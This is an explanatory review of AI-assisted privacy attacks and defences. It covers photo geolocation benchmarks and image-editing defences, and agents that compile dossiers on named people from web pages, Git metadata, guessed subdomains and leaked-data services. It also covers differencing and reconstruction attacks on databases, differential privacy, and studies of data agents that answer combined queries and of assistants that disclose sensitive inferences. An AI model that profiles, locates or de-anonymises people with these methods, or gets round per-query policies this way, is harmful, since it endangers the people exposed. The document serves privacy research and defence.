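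A more structured method, which Shi and colleagues call GeoTrace, raised these figures to 17.0% and 48.4%. The model first lists the clues without guessing a location. It then narrows the location from country to state, city, neighbourhood and street, using web search to check its guesses. With Gemini 3 Flash, the method used only about one search per photograph.

### Famous landmarks and the 525-image benchmark

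Photographs of famous landmarks inflate scores on location tests. A model can recognise the Eiffel Tower without working anything out, and the photographer probably wasn't hiding the location. To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues used software to find the objects that dominate each picture, and a language model to judge whether any of them was a world-famous landmark that the photographer had meant to show. Between 21% and 55% of the photographs in four common test sets contained one. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 73.0% of these photographs and 48.3% of the others. It placed 30.8% of the landmark photographs within 1 km of the true location, compared with 16.1% of the others.

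Shi and colleagues' benchmark of October 2026 therefore excludes landmarks. They collected 525 outdoor photographs from four existing datasets and their own research group, covering natural, urban and residential scenes and pictures of people. A program first discarded every picture that closely matched descriptions such as "a photo of a landmark". People then inspected the rest and removed famous landmarks, clearly identifiable places and anything that directly stated the location.

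The filter isn't perfect. The Austin photograph passed even though its shop signs point to one district, and the researchers later found other pictures in which a combination of details worked almost like a landmark. Still, the results are a better guide than earlier scores to how well ordinary snapshots can be located. GeoTrace with Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photographs within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. The run cost $95.38, or about 71 cents for each photograph placed within 1 km. The median error was 9 km, but the mean was 521 km because a few guesses were on the wrong side of the world. An attacker would still have to tell the good guesses from the bad ones.

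### Models in 2026

Anthropic published the largest recent comparison in September 2026. It tested models without tools on 6,000 Flickr photographs and took its human scores from an earlier study of competitive GeoGuessr players.

| Model or player | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr, top 0.01% of players | 151 km | – |
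| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr, Gold division | 1,714 km | – |

The best models have a smaller median error than the best players, but the two groups saw different pictures. The players had more information because they could pan and move through street scenes, while the models saw Flickr photographs, which probably include many landmarks. To check for memorisation, Anthropic tested the models on pictures from after their training and got a similar distribution of results.

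The models in this test had no tools, and the photographs were different from the 525 that Shi and colleagues used, so the similar shares of photographs placed within 1 km don't show that the models are equally good. Together, the two studies suggest that by late 2026 a good model could place roughly a quarter of outdoor photographs within 1 km of where they were taken.

### The right city and the right address

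Shi and colleagues call a guess within 1 km "street-level", but a circle of that radius covers 3.1 square kilometres. In a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, about 9,400 people live inside it. A circle with a 25 km radius has 625 times the area.

*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which the answer had to match the street address or the block. On 600 street scenes from 60 cities worldwide, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city 67.3% of the time but the right street only 4.8% of the time. For o3, the figures were 58.0% and 3.0%. City-level accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how often a model can find someone's address.

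Revealing the address endangers a person most. A stranger can use it to visit or watch the house, or to look up who lives there, as the agent in the Swiss location test did. The correct city is usually only one more quasi-identifier, but it may be enough to endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner.

### Notices, noise and edited clues

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could protect a photograph before posting it by adding a visible notice that geolocation was prohibited. With the notice, the share of photographs without an answer rose from 33% to 94% for o3 alone and from 21% to 84% for an agent built on o3. The notice had less effect on GPT-4o, where the share rose from 54% to 74% for the model alone and from 10% to 17% for the agent. The GPT-4o agent still named the right city for 21% of photographs, down from 27%. The notice also spoils the picture, and it works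 only if the model complies. Falsifying the hidden location data made almost no difference, because the models worked from the visible scene.

Other defences change the image itself. Xu and colleagues compared several on 172 DoxBench photographs, mostly of people in public places. Their own tool, GeoCloak, edits one small clue. Adversarial noise, unlike random grain, is a pattern computed to mislead image models. The table shows the results against o3 and the share of pictures that 20 volunteers judged to look natural.

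| Defence | Right city | Right street | Looked natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 13.4% | 98.1% |
| Random noise | 32.6% | 12.3% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial noise | 7.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Cover one clue | 25.4% | 9.8% | – |
| Blur one clue | 24.0% | 10.1% | – |
| GeoCloak | 9.4% | 3.1% | 85.4% |

Random noise damaged the pictures without protecting them. Adversarial noise protected them slightly better than GeoCloak, but almost nobody thought the results looked natural. In the researchers' example, the adversarial method also shrank the image from 2048 × 1536 pixels to 224 × 224, which alone would make small signs unreadable.

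GeoCloak uses o3 to find a small, informative clue in a photograph, then creates three versions that remove the clue, replace it or add a misleading one. It keeps the version that moves o3's guess farthest. Since o3 helped choose the edits, the other seven models are a fairer test. On average, the rate at which those seven named the correct city fell from about 22% to 5%. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was an agent with search tools.

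Removing a clue from a photograph often fails to hide the location because the model uses the remaining clues. Erasing a jeweller's shopfront from a photograph of a street in Columbus, Ohio, didn't change the model's guess, but adding a false plaque changed the guess to Florida. When GeoCloak only removed clues, o3 still named the right city for 22.1% of photographs, compared with 13.2% when GeoCloak only added false ones.

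Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with their own defence, GeoShift, which selects a similar-looking false location and edits several clues to match it. Against GeoTrace with GPT-5-mini, removing clues cut the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location from 17.0% to 10.9%, while GeoShift cut it to 2.5%. Against Gemini 3 Flash, GeoShift cut it from 25.7% to 3.8%. In about two-thirds of the cases where GeoShift failed to prevent a precise guess, the attacking model detected that the clues conflicted.

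Wu and colleagues' tool, also called GeoCloak but unrelated to Xu and colleagues', combines edits with limited noise. They tested it on landmark-free photographs against GeoVista, a small open model trained to use tools. GeoVista had outscored GPT-5 at naming cities on its developers' own test, according to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near parity with top commercial models*. GeoCloak reduced the share of photographs for which GeoVista named the correct city from 35.2% to 11.1%, while two methods that used only adversarial noise left it at 15.6% and 21.4%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, GeoCloak reduced the share from 51.3% to 13.8%. When an attacker suspected editing and told the models to discard conflicting clues, the average across five models rose from 11.1% to 15.9%.

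These edits are practical for a few pictures. Shi and colleagues' version cost about 6 cents and took 36 seconds per photograph, while Wu and colleagues' typically cost 32 cents and took eight minutes. Both need the true location, so anyone using a commercial model gives the provider the information they want to hide. Running open models locally avoids this, but in Shi and colleagues' test it gave weaker protection and more visible changes.

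The edits also make the photograph false. In one GeoShift example, edits to a picture of a ship in San Diego gave the ship a new name and added an Australian flag and the word "Sydney". Such changes barely affect image-similarity scores, but they will also mislead friends who see the picture.

Someone who posts several pictures of the same place gives an attacker more to compare, and if each picture is altered separately, the edits may point to different false locations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested another image-altering defence on sets of three photographs from the same post. The protection reduced the share of sets that GPT-5 located to within 25 km from 78% to 25%, and the share for Claude Opus 4.5 from 88% to 44%. Combining pictures can therefore defeat the protection, but judging by the percentages, each test included only about eight or nine sets, which is too few to estimate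 how often this happens.

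## Compiling a dossier on a named person

Most of the attacks described so far identify the person behind an anonymous record, but many snoopers already have the name. An employer, a former partner or a government agency may want to find out where Ruth Calder lives, who her relatives are and whether she has been ill. Public pages may state some of this, and an agent has to infer the rest from pages that each reveal little.

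### Stated, inferred and combined facts

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the facts in such a dossier by how much reasoning it takes to reach them.

Stated facts appear outright on a page, such as a person's email address or phone number. Anyone with a search engine can find them.

An inferred fact can be worked out from a single source, even though it isn't stated there. In an example that Chen and colleagues take from earlier research, a blogger complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are typical of Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and the series first aired in 1990. The blogger is therefore probably a woman in Melbourne aged about 45 to 50, although none of the clues is conclusive.

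Some facts about a person can be inferred only by combining several sources. In the researchers' study, one participant's homepage linked to a social media account about hobbies. Many posts came from cafés near the participant's workplace in one city, the weekend posts came from a second city, and posts from both regularly featured expensive restaurants. The agent used this pattern to infer the participant's weekly journey, the location of the family home and a rough income bracket. The participant confirmed all three and was shocked, because no single post contained any of them.

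Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who considered combined facts more invasive than inferred ones, and inferred facts more invasive than stated ones. The respondents disagreed widely about whether looking into someone's public information invades that person's privacy at all.

### How IcebergExplorer builds a profile

Chen and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer to measure how much a stranger could find out about someone. It starts with the person's full name and main affiliation, then repeats five steps.

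1. Search. The agent writes queries based on what it already knows about the person.
2. Filter. It scores the short excerpt under each search result for relevance, novelty and likely value, and opens only the pages with a high enough total.
3. Verify. It extracts the passages about the person and drops the page if it isn't confident that they concern the right one.
4. Update. It adds new facts, replaces outdated ones and deletes any that new evidence contradicts. It also examines pictures for readable text and signs of where someone took them.
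5. Combine. It looks for conclusions that follow only from several sources together, and for gaps to fill in the next round.

The agent adds links from each verified page to its list of pages to open, so one homepage can lead to a code repository and from there to a social media account. Files can also contain hidden data. Of 49 PDFs that the agent collected in one set of runs, 15 included details about their author and the software that produced them. Seven of 49 images still had camera data, sometimes including a location.

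The researchers tested the agent on 30 consenting computer scientists, each the first author on a paper at a recent conference. Two annotators checked every fact and web address by hand and removed duplicates. Both annotators checked the same 30% or so of the material, and they agreed on more than 95% of it. For comparison, three doctoral students in computer science did the same task. The table shows averages per person.

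| Searcher | Minutes | Facts found | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9 | 95.9 | 93.1% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 13.5 | 100.7 | 79.2% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 5.3 | 70.3 | 92.4% |
| Agent with Qwen3 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 78.2% |
| Doctoral students | 18.2 | 15.4 | 100% |

Chen and colleagues' summary of their result, over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, combines figures from different models. The cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o was fast and accurate but found about a quarter fewer facts. The broader finding holds for three of the four models, which found four to seven times as many facts as the students.

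Chen and colleagues call the students "human experts", but the students were not trained investigators, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent would do against a professional. The targets were also unusually easy to research. The researchers chose academics because so much reliable information about them is online, and describe the test as a near worst case. However, all four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

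### A test against private detectives

Paleka and colleagues compared an agent with professionals in a study published on 1 December 2026. The agent used only sources that anyone can query online, and everyone it investigated had volunteered. The questions were deliberately intrusive and covered family, relationships and location.

*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article about the study, reports that the researchers hired three private detectives at an average of $72 an hour. The detectives and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers.

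| Investigator | Average cost per investigation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detectives | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | About 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the detectives at about one-eighteenth of the cost. It also answered 15 questions that all three had failed to answer.

A larger query budget produced more correct answers, but with diminishing returns. With about 12.6 questions about each volunteer, the first $16 bought about seven correct answers, at just over $2 each. The next $54 bought about three more at roughly $19 each, still less than the detectives' average of about $41 per correct answer.

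The detectives could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services, and spent about four hours on an investigation. They couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use some sources that aren't available online. The test therefore compares only desk research, and a detective who could also talk to neighbours might find answers that aren't in any database.

The sample of seven volunteers is also very small. Each accounts for about a seventh of the questions, so one person with an unusually open or private life could shift the scores considerably. Readers also can't tell from a score of 78% whether the agent answered the other 22% wrongly or left them blank.

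### What the dossiers contained

In the main part of the study, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers. According to Antipov, the average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost around $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read their dossiers in full and completed a questionnaire.

Some discoveries were very private. The agent reconstructed the dates of two romantic relationships and showed that they had overlapped. It found that one volunteer had an undisclosed family connection to a senior military officer and that another had a relative in a psychiatric institution. It also found home addresses, reconstructed travel histories and linked anonymous accounts to their owners. Paleka and colleagues say that the agent recovers evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses only occasionally.

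About 80% of respondents found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median respondent counted 11 surprising findings. Yet only 27% rated the potential harm from disclosure as high. They may have judged the harm by their present circumstances, which could change if, for example, someone dangerous wanted their home address.

Some of this information came from posts by the volunteers' relatives and acquaintances. Chen and colleagues found the same in a second test, in which 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds reviewed their own profiles. Three-quarters found information that someone had published without their consent, and all felt unable to control it. Posting carefully therefore offers limited protection to people whose university, employer or relatives post freely about them.

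### Beyond web search

Some facts were not on any page that a search engine would return. One method that Paleka and colleagues mention uses Git, which programmers use to record changes to code. Git records the time of each change and usually the time zone of the programmer's computer. A programmer whose changes show Central European time for years and Japanese time for two weeks in April has probably been on a trip. The time zone doesn't identify the city the person visited, but a photograph of a hotel room might.

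The agent also guessed subdomains, which are separate addresses under one website's name. The owner of a personal site might keep a family album at such an address and consider it private because nothing links to it. If the album has no password, anyone who guesses the address can open it. People have long been able to guess these addresses by hand, but few would bother for an ordinary person's website.

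Antipov reports that the agent's sources also included commercial databases, some of which let customers search data from past leaks. Such searches are at the edge of what counts as ordinary access. The agent didn't break into anything or log in with someone else's password, and any customer could buy the same search. But the leaked data was available only because someone had failed to protect it. A leaked customer list can connect a name to an old email address, which may lead to a forgotten forum account. The results therefore show what an attacker can buy and find online, which is more than they could learn from pages that people chose to make public.

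### People with the same name

An agent that starts with a name has to keep other people with that name out of the dossier. Suppose 50,000 people in a country share a name. If 1 in 132 people live in the target's metropolitan area and 1 in 500 share the target's trade, an average of 0.76 other people will match on name, area and trade, and the chance of at least one match is 53%. If only 60 people share the name, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

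To help the agent identify the right person, Chen and colleagues supplied each person's affiliation, and Paleka and colleagues supplied enough information to distinguish the volunteer from others with the same name. But the agent still has to decide whether each page is about that person, and many pages give no employer or city.

IcebergExplorer's first filter shows how the wrong person can get in. The agent adds a page's scores for relevance, novelty and likely value, and opens the page if

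relevance + novelty + value ≥ φ,

where φ is a fixed threshold. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 15. A page that repeats known facts about the right person might score 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, so the agent skips it. A page about somebody else with the same name might score 4 + 8 + 5 = 17, because almost everything about a stranger is new. The agent opens that page and has to rely on its next check to reject it.

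If the check fails, the stranger's details enter the profile. The agent then compares later pages with the profile, so more pages about the stranger may look relevant. IcebergExplorer guards against this by keeping the original name and affiliation in view throughout, and it can delete a fact when later evidence contradicts it.

With these protections, between 99.5% and 100% of the web addresses that the three strongest models cited for the academics were accessible and concerned the right person. In the second test, with more varied volunteers, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 99.5% to 70.4%. Broken links also count as failures and may explain part of the fall, but the model probably also confused some volunteers with other people, since an ordinary job identifies someone much less precisely than a university affiliation does.

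### Errors about private life

Almost 97% of the volunteers in Paleka and colleagues' study found at least one error in their dossiers. A close check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the claims were false and nobody could confidently judge another 2%. Both results can hold because the dossiers are long. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error.

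One agent mistakenly identified a Facebook page for a family's cat as the profile of a volunteer's sister. In a more damaging error, the agent cast unfounded doubt on a volunteer's professional achievements. An agent could make this kind of mistake by treating a lack of online evidence as evidence that something never happened. Antipov warns that a long, convincing dossier can pass for a verified document.

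The error rate may also be higher than the 3% average for the claims that matter most. Suppose a dossier has 90 routine claims about jobs and education, of which 1% are false, and 10 claims about private life, of which 21% are false. That makes 0.9 + 2.1 = 3 false claims in 100, which is still 3% overall.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy does vary with the kind of information. They report the agent's accuracy for each of 17 kinds of personal information that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive. It ranged from 59% to 100% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 21% to 100% with GPT-4.1. Some kinds contained only a few facts, which exaggerates these ranges, but an average of 93% is clearly a poor guide to whether any particular claim is correct.

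The way Chen and colleagues define the agent's goal gives it little reason to leave out doubtful facts. If K is the set of facts in the profile and G is the set of all true facts that someone could discover about the person, the agent tries to maximise

|K ∩ G|,

which is the number of true facts in the profile. A false fact costs nothing. GPT-4.1's average profile of 101 facts contained about 80 true ones and 21 false ones, and would score the same if the agent removed all 21. The verification step does remove some errors, but a goal that subtracted points for false claims would suit a dossier about somebody's private life better.

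A profile with errors can still be useful to someone who wants to influence its subject. In Chen and colleagues' second test, volunteers compared titles for social media posts without knowing how the model had produced them. Titles based on IcebergExplorer's profile won 93% of the votes against titles based on the same model's ordinary web search. A few wrong details matter little to an advertiser or a fraudster who sends thousands of messages, but they can do serious harm when an employer uses a dossier to make a decision about one person.

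### Volunteers as judges

Volunteers rated the accuracy of their dossiers at 8.2 out of 10 on average. In the close check of 20 dossiers, about 95% of claims were true, which implies a higher score. People probably don't score a dossier by counting its claims, since one serious error, such as a false suggestion about a marriage, can outweigh many correct job titles.

Researchers can check a dossier's claims by asking the volunteer it describes, whereas nobody could confirm the names in the studies of redacted interviews. The volunteer may be the only person who knows whether an anonymous account is theirs or whether two relationships overlapped. But volunteers' answers are least reliable for some of the most intrusive claims, because they may deny an embarrassing claim that is true or not know the facts about a distant relative.

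People checking their own profiles may also be more lenient than outside annotators. GPT-4.1's facts were 79% accurate when annotators checked the academics' profiles, but 92% accurate when the volunteers in the second test checked their own. Leniency is only one possible explanation, since the two groups differed and volunteers could confirm true facts that annotators couldn't trace to a public source. Still, it is odd that accuracy rose when almost 30% of the cited web addresses failed the check.

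Self-selection and dropout add more uncertainty. People who volunteer for such a study may be more curious about their online traces than most, or less afraid of what an agent will find. About 50 of the 140 people with dossiers didn't complete the questionnaire. If people with thin or badly wrong dossiers lost interest, the average rating is too high, but if the most alarmed people dropped out, the reported harm is too low.

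### Thirty hours of work

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At the detectives' average rate, 30 hours would cost $2,160, about 22 times the agent's $100. This is close to the 18-fold difference in the detective test, but it relies on guesses by people who mostly aren't professional investigators. They were looking at a 12,800-word document when they guessed, and its length may have impressed them as much as its contents. A detective might find the same important facts without writing so much.

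The researchers did time people on smaller tasks. The detectives spent about four hours trying to answer a dozen questions about a volunteer. Chen and colleagues' students found one fact every 71 seconds. At that pace, they would need just under two hours to match the 96 facts that the agent found with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they would probably take longer because they would slow down after finding the easy facts. Neither measurement shows how long a full dossier would take, because no detective or student wrote one.

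## Databases and systems that answer only permitted queries

An agent compiling a dossier can read any page it finds, but many databases restrict what users can see. A payroll system might give managers totals and averages but never one person's salary, and a statistics office publishes counts but withholds the census forms. An attacker has to work out the hidden values from the permitted answers.

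### Two permitted questions

Suppose a firm has 12 employees, and its payroll system answers only questions about groups of ten or more. A manager asks for the total of all salaries and gets 960,000. The manager then asks for the total for the 11 employees hired before this year and gets 890,000. The one employee hired this year must therefore earn 70,000.

This is a differencing attack. Both questions were permitted, and the minimum group size didn't prevent it, because subtracting one large group from another can leave a single person. Asking the same question in December and again in January works just as well if one person joined the group in between.

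*SAFENLIDB* (2025), a study of databases that people can query in ordinary language, describes an attack that uses overlapping ranges. One query covers students numbered 1 to 9 and the next covers 1 to 10, so any difference between the answers comes from student 10. In another example, which needs no arithmetic, one query lists every student's exam rank and disability status without names, and a second asks for the name of the student ranked tenth. The rank is common to both, so it links the student's name to their disability status.

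A system that refuses any question overlapping too closely with an earlier one can still reveal private data, because it compares questions only in pairs. Suppose Ann and Bob together earn 130,000, Bob and Cem 150,000, and Ann and Cem 140,000. No two of these totals reveal a salary, but all three together reveal that Ann earns 60,000, Bob 70,000 and Cem 80,000. To prevent this, the system would have to check each new question against every combination of its past answers, including answers it gave to other people.

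### How much noise prevents reconstruction

A system can answer inexactly instead of refusing. If the payroll system shifted each total by a random amount of up to 50,000, the manager's subtraction could be off by as much as 100,000, which is more than the newcomer's salary. But an attacker may ask thousands of questions and combine the answers.

In 2003, Dinur and Nissim worked out how much noise it takes to withstand this. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) describes their setting. The database is a list of n zeros and ones, which could record whether each of n people has an illness. The attacker can choose any group and ask how many ones it contains, and every answer is wrong by at most B.

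An attacker who could ask about every possible group would only need to find a list of zeros and ones that fits every answer to within B. The people whom this list wrongly marks as healthy are all ill, so the true count for that group is its size, while the list gives a count of zero. The database's answer is within B of both numbers, so the group has at most 2B members. The same applies to people wrongly marked as ill, so the list is wrong about at most 4B people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

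Nobody could ask that many questions, since 1,000 people form 2^1000 possible groups. Dinur and Nissim's second result is more important in practice. They proved that a feasible number of questions about random groups is enough to reconstruct nearly the whole list if the errors are much smaller than √n. If two lists disagree about many people, their counts for a random group typically differ by around √n, so much smaller errors can't hide which list is right.

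For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the database. For a million people, it is 1,000, or 0.1%, so a larger database can give proportionally more accurate answers. But noise of about √n is only the minimum needed against an attacker who can ask many questions, and it doesn't guarantee that every individual is safe.

### Differential privacy and its budget

This result led to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's presence can change the answers. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, a review of reconstruction attacks, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. For every set S of possible answers,

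Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.11, and if ε is 1, by at most 2.72. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone is in the database can become at most 52.5% sure after an answer with ε = 0.1, or 73% sure with ε = 1.

For numerical answers, the usual method is to draw random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero, with a scale of

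Δ / ε,

where Δ is the most that one person can change the true answer. The scale is also the average size of the error. One person changes a count by at most 1, so a count released with ε = 0.1 is off by 10 on average. If the highest possible salary is 200,000, a payroll total with ε = 1 is off by 200,000 on average. That makes the total useless for a firm with 12 employees, but it is an error of only 0.02% for a company with 12,000 employees and a payroll of 960 million.

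Privacy losses add up, so ten answers with ε = 0.1 each can bring the total loss to 1. The data holder sets a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and the system stops answering new questions once the budget is used up. Without a budget, an attacker could ask the same question k times and average the answers. If each answer has independent noise, the average's typical error is √k times smaller than a single answer's. Repeating the count a hundred times would therefore cut the typical error by a factor of ten. It would also raise the total loss to 10, which guarantees almost no protection because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 22,000.

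Under a fixed privacy budget, an attacker who asks the same question k times and averages the answers ends up with an error √k times larger than if they had used the whole budget on one answer. Splitting the budget makes the noise in each answer k times larger, and averaging reduces it only by a factor of √k.

Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, measured the averaging effect on medical values such as age and blood-test results. In their simulation, an untrustworthy online service kept asking a patient's AI agent for the same value, and the agent added fresh noise each time. The service's average error fell from 16.5% with two noisy copies to 5.9% with 17, close to the 5.7% that the square-root rule predicts. When the agent added noise only once and repeated the resulting value, the error stayed at 22.4%.

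Adding noise separately to related values can leak extra information. Someone's body-mass index depends on their height and weight, so releasing all three with separate noise tells an attacker more about each. Anshumaan and colleagues therefore calculate the index from the noisy height and weight, so releasing it reveals nothing beyond those two noisy values.

A single budget also has to cover everyone who might pool their answers. If each account gets its own budget, an attacker with 100 accounts has 100 budgets. Agents make the accounting harder because they issue many queries in a single task. Lahjouji and Colaco say that tracking a budget across an agent's whole session is an open problem.

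### Automated attacks before agents

Researchers had automated the search for such attacks before they turned to agents. QuerySnout, which Crețu, Houssiau and colleagues published in 2022, searches for questions whose combined answers reveal a secret about a chosen person. It tries sets of questions on data where the secrets are already known, keeps and varies the sets that work best, then tests the new versions. It also learns how to combine the answers. The attacks it found worked at least as well as the best ones experts had designed by hand.

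QuerySnout needs a database it can query. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) instead attacks a fixed list of published counts. Its program first looks for a dataset that fits all the counts and records the target's secret value in that dataset. It then looks for another dataset that fits the counts but gives the target a different value. If there is none, the first value must be right. Otherwise, a statistical model picks the most likely value.

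Mao and colleagues tested the program on data from the U.S. Census Bureau, using fewer counts than there were people. At one setting, it identified 14% of the people who had a trait and wrongly attributed the trait to only 1 in 1,000 of those who didn't. If half of the population has the trait, about 99% of the program's attributions are correct at that setting, but if only 1% has it, 59% are. The test assumes an attacker who knows all of the target's other details, knows that nobody else in the data shares them, and has a similar dataset to learn from.

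### How much harm reconstruction does

Domingo-Ferrer argues that the research literature makes privacy attacks look more effective than they are. Most of his paper concerns attempts to extract training data from machine-learning models, but three of his arguments also apply to databases. Many different databases may fit the same published answers, so the one an attacker reconstructs may not be the real one. If the data covers only a sample of the population, a record that seems to match the attacker's neighbour may belong to somebody else. And if several people look identical to the attacker but have different incomes, the attacker can't tell which income is the neighbour's.

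The payroll example shows the limits of these arguments. Many lists of 12 salaries fit the two totals, but the newcomer earns 70,000 in all of them. An attacker who wants one person's secret doesn't need to reconstruct the rest. A payroll also covers all employees, so the newcomer can't claim that the figure belongs to someone outside the data. The arguments are stronger for surveys, which usually include only a small part of the population.

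A correct guess may also reveal nothing specific to the person's record. If a table shows that most electricians in a city earn about 70,000, anyone can make a good guess about the pay of Ruth Calder, an electrician there, even if she isn't in the table. To measure this effect, Golob and colleagues ran the same attacks on people whose records had gone into a published table and on similar people whose records had not. They tested 14 attacks on tables produced by 13 methods of altering or synthesising data. Most of the attackers' success came from general patterns, which made people outside the data predictable too. But some methods, notably one type of AI generator, leaked individual records, mostly those of unusual people.

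Differential privacy isn't meant to hide general patterns, which are usually the reason for publishing the data. In the same tests, lowering ε reduced reconstruction only once ε was below about 10. Above that level, the attacks' accuracy depended on how much detail the synthetic data could represent rather than on the noise. Settings that give meaningful privacy can also cut a machine-learning model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more, according to Domingo-Ferrer.

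### Company agents that a user steers

Many companies now let employees query databases through an AI agent. An analyst types a request in ordinary language, and the agent writes the queries, runs them and summarises the results. In *Data Agents Under Attack* (June 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested six such agents against attacks by a malicious employee or someone using an employee's account.

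In one example, the user asks for the total tax paid in all regions and then for the total in all regions except the North, which has a single taxpayer. The agent answers both because it checks each query separately, and the user can subtract one total from the other to find what that taxpayer paid. Many agents also connect to the database through a shared account with access to more data than the individual user is allowed to see. The database then can't identify the user, so it can't enforce that user's limits.

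The researchers tested 14 kinds of attack, most of which involved planting false data or wasting computing power. Two of them combined permitted answers to reveal protected information. In one, the user asks each question and puts the answers together. In the other, the user states a single broad goal, and the agent breaks it into permitted queries and combines the results. The user is still the attacker in the second case, because the user chose the goal.

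| Agent | Success when the user asks each question | Success when the agent plans the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| BigQuery (Google) | 12% | 12% |
| Genie Code (Databricks) | 0% | 4% |

Each percentage comes from 25 attempts, with five methods each tried on five databases. Genie Code's 4% is therefore a single success, and its 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers chose the methods for variety, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary employee would succeed.

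Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one limited to a single reply, so some successes may not reveal a person's full record. Some attacks failed because the agent was incompetent rather than secure. For example, DataInterpreter, one of the open-source agents, often failed to connect its task to the database.

The researchers also ran one of the open-source agents, DB-GPT, with four different language models.

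| Model | User asks each question | Agent plans the questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |

With the last three models, the attack succeeded in 19 of 75 attempts when the user asked each question, but in only 5 of 75 when the agent did the planning, possibly because a broad goal shows the model what the user is after, while each separate question looks harmless. The study didn't test this, and the two commercial agents show no such gap.

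Genie Code resisted most attempts to make it break its rules and often cited the policy it was following. But a policy applied to one request at a time can't stop a differencing attack, because each request in the attack complies with the policy. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tracking what an agent has disclosed over a whole session. They attribute these attacks to missing protections such as minimum group sizes, query limits and differential privacy, so their results don't show whether an agent could get around those protections.

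### Agents as attackers

Few published tests, if any, have an agent attack a database that adds noise or limits the number of questions. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest experiment, by Patil and colleagues (2025). A hostile agent questioned several other agents in turn, each of which held part of the data, and combined their answers to infer sensitive facts. This is closer to linking customer tables than to defeating noise.

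Lahjouji and Colaco also describe automated attacks on assistants that search private documents. These attacks can determine, using only ordinary questions, whether a particular document is in the collection. A document's presence can itself be sensitive, for example if the collection holds the files of patients with one disease.

An agent that can run code could probably carry out the calculations in a differencing attack. Subtracting totals, averaging repeated answers and solving simultaneous equations are routine, and GPT-5 managed a harder analysis when it matched noisy film ratings. Such an agent would threaten databases that rely on simple rules such as a minimum group size. A properly enforced differential-privacy budget should protect against it, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or computing power.

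### Inference across email, calendars and files

Personal assistants raise a related problem, because they can read several of their user's accounts. Qiao and colleagues describe an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, the calendar shows a lunch with someone called Jason, and the contacts list identifies Jason as a recruiter for a competitor. The search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for a new job and says so in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

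To measure how often this happens, the researchers built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 invented cases. In each one, the agent chooses among six tools, reads prepared results from those it selects and completes a harmless task. Combining two to five of the results reveals a sensitive conclusion that no single result reveals. The task never requires the agent to mention this conclusion.

Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two sources to 93.4% when it depended on five. Instructions to protect privacy helped only a little. For the four models that the researchers also ran with step-by-step reasoning, the best instruction reduced disclosure from 81.4% to 69.8%. Additional training reduced one model's disclosure rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases.

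These rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the researchers designed every case to contain a hidden conclusion and put part of the evidence in each result the task required. They also counted a disclosure whenever the answer stated or clearly implied the conclusion, whether or not the answer reached someone who shouldn't know it. On a random 30% of the cases, human judgments matched the automated scoring about 90% of the time.

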